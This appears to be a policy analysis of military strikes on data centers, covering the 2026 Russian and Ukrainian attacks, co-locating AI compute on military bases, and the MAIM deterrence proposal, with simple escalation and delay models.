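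Soliman also thinks Gulf states can defend the data centers. By Soliman's figures, the defenses stopped all but 253 of the 5,208 drones Iran launched through May 6, or about 95 percent, and about 93 percent of 2,201 ballistic missiles. Those rates are high, but an attacker can send more than one drone at a building. If each drone has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, 14 drones have about an even chance of landing at least one hit. Shaheds are cheap compared with a data center, and Amazon's experience shows that a few hits can put one out of service for months. A country that relies on interception alone would need a better rate around its most valuable sites than it achieved overall.

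Cheap power and short delays are good reasons to build data centers in the Gulf whether or not Washington will fight for them. But rather than relying on an implied American interest in defending them, Soliman suggests formal arrangements, either with the United States or among Gulf states, that would give compute the same priority as energy facilities. An explicit American promise would be closer to the flag on the Kuwaiti tankers than the prewar bet on American protection was, because Iran would know in advance which sites it covered. It would also be the kind of new security commitment that Brookings warns the United States against drifting into.

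## Data centers struck in Russia and Ukraine in 2026

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five data centers inside Russia in eleven days, after weeks of Russian attacks on data centers in Kyiv. Few threats of retaliation are more credible than a nuclear-armed state's threat to respond to attacks on its own soil, so these strikes challenge the idea that fear of retaliation protects buildings on a state's territory. But the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so the strikes may reveal less about whether such threats deter attacks in peacetime.

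### The Russian strikes

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites in mid-September, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). On September 23 an attack on data centers in Kyiv disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Another attack overnight destroyed a data center that housed a web hosting company's servers. By October 8 Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026).

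On September 26, Russia's Defense Ministry said it had struck the data centers because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces," according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The next day it said two more sites, run by the telecom companies Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, had supplied Ukrainian troops with high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). In early October it made a similar claim about four others, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026).

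Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications. That does not disprove the ministry's claim, because the army could have used the sites and switched to others. But the claim explains little about why Russia chose these targets. An army at war sends some traffic over commercial networks, so Russia could say the same of almost any large internet provider in Ukraine.

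The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia was mainly trying to hurt Ukraine's economy, because its 2026 offensives had failed and the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win. Russia targeted data centers after ports, railways and warehouses.

The damage to Ukraine was fairly limited. One company, Datagroup, kept all its services running from backup sites, but the shutdown of another, Cosmonova, interrupted several television channels. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so no single site matters much. The country also moved critical government and banking workloads abroad in 2022, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis from a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University and Oxford.

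### The Ukrainian strikes

Ukraine's first target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a taxi service and a large cloud business. *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (The Moscow Times, 2026) called the October 8 strike the first confirmed attack on Russian data infrastructure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

| Date in October | Site | What it housed | Reported effect |
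|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo, Ryazan region | Cloud servers and two supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Yandex servers | Part of the site disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Yandex servers | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo, Saratov region | Unfinished, with Russia's biggest supercomputer due in 2027 | Apparent damage to the building |
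| 18 | VK, near St. Petersburg | Social network servers | Extent undisclosed |

The three Yandex strikes disrupted many services outside the company. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* lists Russian Railways, the bank T-Bank and the phone company MegaFon among those affected on the first day. The outages later affected airport websites, digital wallets and glucose monitors, according to DIESL. Yandex keeps copies of cloud files at several sites, but customers who rented virtual machines had to arrange their own backups.

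DIESL argues that Russia had more to lose than Ukraine from this kind of warfare. Western sanctions and Russia's own policy of "digital sovereignty" had concentrated its important workloads in domestic data centers, and Russian companies had few places abroad to store their data. Ukraine could keep data in other European countries, which Russia could not bomb without widening the war.

The supercomputers may be the most lasting loss. Yandex trained AI models on three of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo and Galushkin at one of the other two sites. Fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three, according to specialists cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). Soot may have reached the electronics because the cooling systems draw in outside air. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined chips could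 take years. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said by October 14 whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

The chips are Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model that is old by American standards. An American company that lost them could order something better, but because of sanctions, Russia can buy replacements only through intermediaries and at high cost. This raises V, the first section's term for the value of destroying the site, because an attacker gains more from destroying chips that the owner would struggle to replace.

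Drones attacked an unfinished data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, but did not interrupt the bank's services. The Russian military blogger Alexander Kots took this as proof that the state-controlled bank protects its assets better than Yandex does. His argument is weak because a data center still under construction had few services to interrupt. Photos in The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) suggest that the strike damaged the building. The attack on the city also damaged homes and killed one person.

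VK confirmed the attack on its data center but denied that it had affected services. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike* that the monitoring group NetBlocks measured VK's connectivity at 56 percent of normal. The strike may not have caused the drop.

By October 23, experts were predicting that repairs would take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) described the October attacks as a further burden on an industry already short of chips and electricity.

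### Ukraine's reasons

President Zelensky presented the first strike as retaliation. On October 8, he told journalists that Russia was still hitting Ukrainian data centers, then said, "We hit back." He declined to give details. RBC-Ukraine paraphrased him as saying that Ukraine was answering Russian strikes in a mirror-like way, but those words are not in the quotation it printed. Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian security official, wrote that Ukraine could respond in kind.

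A few days later Zelensky said the strikes had also silenced Russian bots, making social media easier to bear. Allnutt (2026) reported in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* that researchers doubted this. Automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to about 0.4 percent of its recent peak, but most of that traffic had come from programs that index websites for Yandex's search engine.

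Reuters said the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of sites is consistent with that, since Ukraine hit all three of Yandex's supercomputers and the future home of Sberbank's largest. But Yandex also ran ordinary cloud services at those sites, so Ukraine could have chosen them just to cause outages. The effect on AI worldwide is probably small, because Russia is behind the United States and China. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that the gap is as much as three to five years, although Sberbank puts it at no more than nine months.

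A simpler explanation for the strikes is that Ukraine wanted to cause economic damage. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes months of earlier Ukrainian attacks on infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, and the data center strikes extended that campaign. A company like Yandex is a good target for this purpose because so many other businesses rent its servers.

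### Whether military ties decided the targets

Ukraine's choices of target give little support to critics of co-location, who expect an enemy to prefer data centers with visible links to the armed forces. Ukraine publicly justified the Sasovo strike by pointing to what Russia had done to Ukrainian data centers. In his remarks on the strike, Zelensky did not say that Yandex worked for the Russian military. Yandex may still do such work, since a cloud company of its size could have military customers that outsiders don't know about.

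DIESL also found that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector web domains appear to depend directly on Yandex. This made Yandex a much better target for getting the attention of ordinary Russians and businesses than for paralyzing the Russian state.

Yandex was almost certainly the target of the Sasovo strike, since Ukraine hit two more Yandex sites within three days and Meduza calls the plant that houses the data center a former factory. However, The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) described the strike as hitting the Sasta machine-tool plant, and machine tools can make weapons parts. If the plant was the real target, the strike would be good evidence that a data center can be hit because of its neighbors.

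Russia cited military ties for almost every site it named, but it seems to have used them more to justify the strikes than to choose between sites. It needed some justification because Additional Protocol I binds both countries. The Protocol's ban on reprisals also makes Ukraine's explanation that it was retaliating legally awkward, because its strikes would be lawful only if the Yandex sites were military objectives anyway.

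The five Russian sites belonged to companies, and none was reported to be on a military base. These strikes therefore can't show whether a base would have protected a data center or attracted more drones. A proper comparison would need to include data centers on Russian and Ukrainian bases, which would be hard to count. Armies seldom announce damage to their computers, and journalists would probably report a strike that destroyed a base's servers as a strike on the base.

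The Balakovo site offers a rough substitute because it is close to a hydroelectric plant and to the nuclear power station that supplies its electricity. An attacker worried about hitting either by mistake would have had good reason to choose another target. Ukraine attacked anyway. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that the raid also targeted nearby energy infrastructure. No one reported damage to either power plant. Proximity to the plants did not prevent this attack, but Ukraine may have been confident in its aim, so a similar location could still deter other attacks.

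### Why retaliation in kind did not stop the strikes

Russia began this exchange although its data centers were more exposed than Ukraine's. The risk of retaliation in kind, which might be expected to make each side leave the other's data centers alone, did not deter it.

One possible reason is that the threat was not visible beforehand. Ukraine had gone more than four and a half years without a confirmed strike on a Russian data center. Suppose, using invented numbers like those in earlier sections, that Russia expected a gain of 10 from attacking Ukrainian data centers, a legal and political penalty of 1, and a loss of 40 if Ukraine retaliated in kind. Attacking would look worthwhile if Russia put the chance of retaliation below (10 − 1)/40, or about 23 percent. Russia could easily have inferred a chance that low from Ukraine's past restraint.

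After October 8 Russia could no longer think the risk was small, yet its attacks apparently continued. On October 13 the Russian tabloid Argumenty i Fakty presented further strikes on Ukrainian data centers as retaliation for Yandex. Russian leaders may simply have been angry, but stopping may also have done little to protect their remaining data centers. In a war already under way, what matters is how much continuing raises the risk. If the chance of Ukraine hitting the remaining Russian data centers were 0.9 with continued Russian attacks and 0.8 without them, continuing would add only 0.1. With half of the data centers already damaged and 20 left to lose, the added expected loss would be 0.1 × 20 = 2. Adding the penalty of 1 brings the total to 3, still far below the gain of 10.

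Retaliation deters only if the enemy believes that restraint will be rewarded. Ukraine was attacking Russian refineries, power stations, ports and online retailers as part of a wider economic campaign, so Russia had no strong reason to think that sparing Ukraine's data centers would protect its own.

### Bringing the military to the data centers

Zelensky announced in September that Ukraine had approved additional measures to protect data centers, and he made officials personally responsible for carrying them out. Feoktistov (2026) writes in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* that Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, planned to secure other Yandex sites with the Defense Ministry's help. Until then, Russia had put much of the burden of protection on owners. An August decree lets the state take over the administration of facilities it considers poorly protected.

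The Russian plan would bring the armed forces to the data center, which is roughly the reverse of co-location. Its value would depend mostly on how many drones those forces could stop. Russia said it shot down 399 Ukrainian drones over 18 regions and Crimea on the night of the Sasovo strike, but enough got through to close the data center. Air defense units are also military objectives, so placing them beside the servers would give Ukraine a lawful target there even if the servers had no military use.

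Spreading the servers out may work better. After Ukrainian strikes on its large warehouses, the retailer Wildberries moved its stock into smaller ones, and Meduza suggests that Yandex may do something similar. A supercomputer would be harder to spread out because its chips must be close together to train a large model efficiently.

### What a nuclear arsenal did not deter

Russia's nuclear weapons unsurprisingly did not protect Yandex. A threat to use them over a data center would have been hard to believe, because using them would have harmed Russia far more than losing the data center. Conventional threats could add little deterrence. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities and trying to seize territory, so its retaliation for one more raid on a Russian company could not make Ukraine's situation much worse.

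In peacetime, R would include the whole war that the first missile or drone could start, and even a small chance of war could outweigh the value of a data center. Russia had already invaded Ukraine, the only country known to have openly bombed Russian data centers. By October 2026, Ukraine had hit refineries, power stations and warehouses deep inside Russia and had seen how Russia responded each time. An attacker in peacetime would have no such record to go by, and uncertainty about a nuclear power's response is a good reason for caution.

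These strikes are therefore poor evidence that a foreign state would bomb a data center in Texas or Georgia during a peacetime crisis, though they are better evidence of what happens once a war has begun. Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent attacks on data centers in its territory. Placing the data centers on military bases probably would not have prevented them either, since both sides were already attacking military targets.

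## The proposal to keep AI compute remote and exposed

Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centers during wars they were already fighting. A government might also attack one in peacetime, to stop a rival from building an AI powerful enough to dominate every other country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases MAIM, the standoff mentioned in the first section, on that possibility. The plan needs data centers that a rival can attack without starting a wider war. A tripwire works against the plan because it deters attacks by making them more likely to start a wider war.

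### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country controlled such an AI, it might quickly develop weapons no rival could match, and might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. If the country lost control of the AI, other countries would be in danger too. Either way, rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project.

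The standoff works in five steps.

1. A country considers a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. It knows that rivals would notice, because the project needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide.
3. The rivals would consider it more dangerous to let the project finish than to interfere.
4. They would sabotage it, starting with the mildest method that might work.
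5. Expecting this, the country does not begin, or it accepts limits that both sides can check.

This is a form of deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail.

The methods of sabotage form a ladder, with spying at the bottom. Covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with the training data, comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power. Missile strikes on data centers are near the top, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

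Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to build large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a city. They also advise against fortifying data centers, because a rival that saw servers going into a mountain might attack before the work was finished. They expect that even a government AI project in a desert compound would be a target.

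### Where a tripwire conflicts with the plan

MAIM works only if both sides see a strike on a data center as an attempt to stop one AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage and escalates needlessly. Co-location makes a misreading more likely. A missile aimed at servers on a base may kill soldiers or destroy aircraft, and the defender's commanders would have to consider whether a war had begun. An attacker that foresees this may leave the data center alone, as supporters of a tripwire hope. Or it may hit the defender's forces at the same time, because it expects to be fighting them within hours.

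The conflict is only partial, because a base can be far from any city. The data center planned for Dugway Proving Ground, in the Utah desert, could satisfy the advice about cities, but the Fort Hood parcel close to homes could not. Delaney's advice is harder to reconcile with co-location, because Delaney also advises governments to avoid critical military infrastructure.

| Site | Civilians in danger | Chance that a strike stays limited |
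|---|---|---|
| Edge of a city | Many | Low, because many people could die |
| Remote commercial land | Few | Highest |
| Remote base without nuclear systems | Few | Lower, because the strike also hits the armed forces |
| Remote base with nuclear command or warning systems | Few | Lowest, because the strike could look like the start of a nuclear attack |

A base could also push a rival to escalate, because tighter security would make covert sabotage and hacking harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattacks, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation." Better security is still worth having against thieves and most spies, but it becomes dangerous if a rival believes that its survival depends on stopping the project and missiles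 are the only method left.

### Attacks that hit two systems at once

Nuclear strategists have studied a similar problem for years. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, examines the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces through the satellites, radars and communications that serve both. Conventional weapons increasingly threaten these systems, even those far from the fighting.

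Suppose the United States uses the same satellites to track conventional missiles in a regional war and to watch for a nuclear attack. If its enemy disables the satellites to get more conventional missiles through, the United States also loses part of its nuclear warning system and cannot tell whether the enemy intended that.

*Escalation through Entanglement* identifies three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war.

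- **Crisis instability:** a government fears that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them first.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** a government takes an attack on a shared system as preparation for a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window:** a government fears that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, for example by intercepting missiles, and takes drastic steps while it still can.

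*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls these strikes "incidental attacks" because the attacker wants only to weaken the enemy's conventional forces. Acton argues that the danger is growing. Since the Cold War, the United States has cut costs by keeping fewer backup systems, and it relies more on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war also include attacks on the other side's command systems. No incidental attack has caused a nuclear war, so his argument rests on reasoning about what frightened officials might do.

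In 2018 the United States tried to deter nonnuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems by saying that it might respond with nuclear weapons. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks enemies may dismiss it as bluster. If so, a similar threat to protect a company's servers would be even less believable.

### Whether China mixes its missiles on purpose

China's Rocket Force operates conventional missiles, nuclear missiles and some that can carry either type of warhead, such as the DF-26. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton's scenario in which American forces hunt down DF-26s they believe are conventional and destroy nuclear ones by mistake, which China would see as extremely escalatory.

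Some American experts suspect that China wants its enemies to worry about this. Caitlin Talmadge, for example, argued in 2018 that Beijing probably sees an advantage in mixing nuclear and conventional missiles, because the risk of nuclear escalation may make the United States less willing to go to war. This is the closest existing parallel to entangling data centers with military sites for protection. However, mixed missile forces add a risk of nuclear war that neither government fully controls, whereas a garrison is supposed to make the defender's response more certain.

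In *China's Missile Forces* (2021), David Logan disputes that China planned this mixture of nuclear and conventional missiles. He found that Chinese analysts had paid little attention to the dangers of entanglement but often praised its practical benefits. One senior officer at China's National Defense University cited the "resource savings" from missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and military reports on training emphasized flexibility. Logan concludes that the mixture grew out of the habits and interests of military organizations. He also judges the missile forces to be only moderately entangled, since public sources suggest that nuclear and conventional missiles have separate chains of command. Chinese military writers envision closer integration in future.

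Logan had to rely on public sources, and a government might keep a plan like this secret. But a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, so the lack of Chinese discussion is fairly good evidence that deterrence was not the main purpose. Beijing could still benefit if American analysts work out the danger for themselves, as Talmadge did.

Logan worries most that each government will misjudge the other's intentions. If American officials think China mixed its forces deliberately, they may assume it has prepared for the risks, and take bigger chances. Chinese officials who had never thought about those risks might then assume the worst about an ambiguous American strike.

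The US base leases could cause the same confusion. The Army and Air Force say the leases meet a need for revenue, electricity and computing, but a Chinese planner could easily interpret them as a deliberate attempt to shield AI behind the armed forces. The planner might also assume that Washington has worked out how it would respond to an attack, though there is no public sign that it has.

### A data center beside command systems

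The danger of misreading depends on what else is at the base. When a missile is heading for a base with a nuclear command post, officers there may not know until it lands whether the target is the command post or the server hall, or what kind of warhead it carries. The missile-warning radar at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska raises the same problem. A truck repair depot would create far less of this risk, so a government could avoid most of it by choosing bases without nuclear systems.

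Cyberattacks could cause similar confusion if the data center and the base share equipment. A rival that hacked a company's power plant to interrupt AI training could also disable the backup power that the Army wants such plants to supply to its bases. An open cyberattack on a data center's power is one of the milder methods of sabotage in MAIM, but at such a base it could look like preparation for a military attack. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American policy may allow a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

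The armed forces may also run their own software on the chips. If commanders used the data center to interpret radar data or plan operations, a strike meant to stop an AI project would also weaken their ability to fight. Separating military from civilian computing, which the law of armed conflict already encourages, would remove this source of confusion, but the data center would still be in danger from its location near military facilities.

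The United States would face the same problem if it attacked a Chinese data center. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* reports that Chinese strategists increasingly believe American nonnuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. They would have reason to fear an attack on those forces if an American missile landed near a Chinese missile base, even if Washington said it was aiming at servers.

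Acton's simplest remedy is to make officials aware of these dangers, so that they hesitate before attacking a shared system and before assuming the worst when an enemy attacks one. He also suggests designing command systems to make incidental attacks less likely, whereas putting a valuable AI data center next to a command post would make them more likely.

### How long strikes would delay a rival

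MAIM also assumes that destroying data centers would hold a rival back. According to a 2026 quantitative model, strikes on American or Chinese compute would delay the targeted country by only about one to five years.

The model starts with the amount of effective compute that a superintelligence might need, counting better algorithms as extra chips. It combines forecasts of each country's chip supply with an estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. It then subtracts the compute a strike destroys and calculates how much later the struck country would reach the required amount. China begins with about 14 percent of the world's compute, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike because the model assumes tighter limits on Chinese access to chips.

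| Strike | What it destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers | 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute | Very little delay |
| Chip supply chain | Factories that make and package the most advanced chips | Much longer delay if early, little if late |
| Both together | Existing compute and the factories | Remains effective later than either strike alone |
| Both, followed by continued attacks | Also 90 percent of new compute every month | Longest delay, but the attacks never stop |

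The first row follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its total every year, and a strike destroys 90 units. If its chip deliveries continue as planned, it has 10 + 100 = 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 110 + 200 = 310 after two years instead of 400. Without the strike, it would have reached 310 units about four months earlier.

Attacks on the factories have longer-lasting effects, but the attacker has to act early, because by the time there is clear evidence of a dangerous AI, the defender may already have installed most of the chips it needs. In every scenario, an attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by three years or less.

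The defender can also pool its surviving chips. The model assumes that the government could give nine tenths of them, and of all later chips, to the leading AI company for research. If the country had 100 units of compute and the leading company had 30 of them, a strike that destroyed 60 units would leave 40. The company would then get 36, more than it had before the strike. In the model, pooling almost cancels the effect of the combined strike on data centers and factories. After a strike on the factories alone, pooling can leave the leading company with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

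These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The three-year limit holds only if AI greatly speeds up AI research, so that better algorithms make up for missing chips. If progress depends more on hardware, strikes would delay it longer. Another assumption is that the defender keeps building at full speed after the attack. Private investors might refuse to fund buildings that an enemy keeps bombing, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead.

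### What tripwires at a few sites would change

An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, counting both data centers and chip factories, to cause a delay of several years. Each site may contain several buildings that the attacker has to destroy separately. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

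An attacker might not need to hit the few sites that have tripwires. If it wants to destroy 90 percent of a country's compute, it can avoid all the data centers on bases as long as they hold less than 10 percent. If they hold more, it has to hit at least one, but it can already expect a war because it is bombing dozens of sites across the country.

Suppose a strike on an ordinary data center has a 5 percent chance of starting a major war, and a strike on a data center at a military base has a 20 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the strikes as independent, though they would not be.

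| Attack | Chance of a major war |
|---|---|
| One ordinary site | 5% |
| One site on a base | 20% |
| 30 ordinary sites | 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% |
| 27 ordinary sites and 3 on bases | 1 − 0.95²⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 87% |

Placing a data center on a base quadruples the risk an attacker takes with a single strike but adds only 8 percentage points to the risk of a large campaign. A few tripwires would therefore mostly deter small attacks. According to the model, small attacks cause little delay, so an attacker with good information would have little reason to launch one anyway. The tripwires could still be useful against a rival that wrongly believed one strike would be enough, or that wanted to send a warning.

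The effect would be larger if most of a country's compute were in two or three giant campuses on military bases. An attacker could not avoid them, and a strike on them alone could destroy most of the country's compute. But concentration would also make the strike easier, and the owner could get much of the same protection by spreading the chips over more sites.

### Objections to MAIM and the reply

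Several critics question whether exposed data centers would make anyone safer. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." They also point out that a country loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI project or a rival destroys it. The country may therefore continue and hope for the best, in which case it would have little reason to leave its servers exposed.

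Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not be able to tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage. Moving data centers onto bases would probably make such mistakes more likely, because foreign observers would learn less about what the servers do and have more reason to suspect military work.

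Wildeford and Delaney think that the threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than risk nuclear war by firing missiles at an American data center. In the alternative they describe, the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and hide how far they have advanced. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements about what would provoke an attack. Co-location would fit this strategy much better than it fits MAIM.

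Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that the race to superintelligence creates most of the dangers the critics describe, and that MAIM would make those dangers easier to manage. They also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In their view, a government would sabotage a project because it feared the project, as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program, so the threat works without a promise of retaliation or proof of who was responsible.

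They argue that a country that hardened its data centers would have less money for research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures. On this view, moving an AI project onto a military base could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

The reply is persuasive about the race, which would be dangerous with or without MAIM. It is less persuasive about fortification, because a country that fears sabotage has a defensive reason to fortify its data centers. After Iran's strikes, the UAE reportedly considered putting its most sensitive data inside mountains, which doesn't imply that it was seeking dominance. A rival would also struggle to tell whether a lease on an American base was part of a bid for dominance or a way to pay for base facilities.

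Other researchers at RAND would make AI systems more resilient instead of keeping them exposed. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its AI infrastructure and prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches advanced AI first. Neither approach depends on a tripwire, because resilience makes an attack less tempting by limiting what it can achieve.

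### The case for raising the price of sabotage

If sabotage is the main danger, making it harder or riskier could keep the peace. A rival that could easily disable an American data center might do so on weak evidence, and the United States might retaliate. Co-location could make the rival wait for better evidence, or negotiate. Under MAIM, by contrast, data centers remain easy to attack, so a frightened government might attack too soon.

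How well this works depends on how frightened the rival is. Suppose it would lose 1,000 if another country dominated it and 400 in a war, and ignore the legal and political penalty. If a strike would certainly stop the project, it pays once

s × 1,000 > p × 400

where s is the rival's estimate of the chance that the project leads to domination, and p is again the chance of retaliation. The numbers are invented, with p taken from earlier examples.

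| Data center | p | Strike pays if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States, off base | 0.95 | 38% |
| In the United States, on base | 0.97 | 38.8% |
| Abroad, off base | 0.3 | 12% |
| Abroad, on base | 0.5 | 20% |

Inside the United States, placing the data center on a base makes almost no difference. Making the strike less effective would help much more. If the strike had only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold would double, to 76 percent off base and 77.6 percent on base. In the 2026 model, even large strikes only delay a rival, which is another reason for governments not to attack if they believe the result.

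Putting a data center on a military base could prevent an attack if the site is abroad. A rival that put the chance of domination at 15 percent would attack an ordinary data center there but not one on a base. However, the rival might take the move onto a base as a sign that the project was more dangerous than it had thought. If its estimate rose to 25 percent, it would attack despite the higher risk of retaliation. The owner could try to reassure the rival by letting inspectors see what the servers do, but inspections are harder on a military site.
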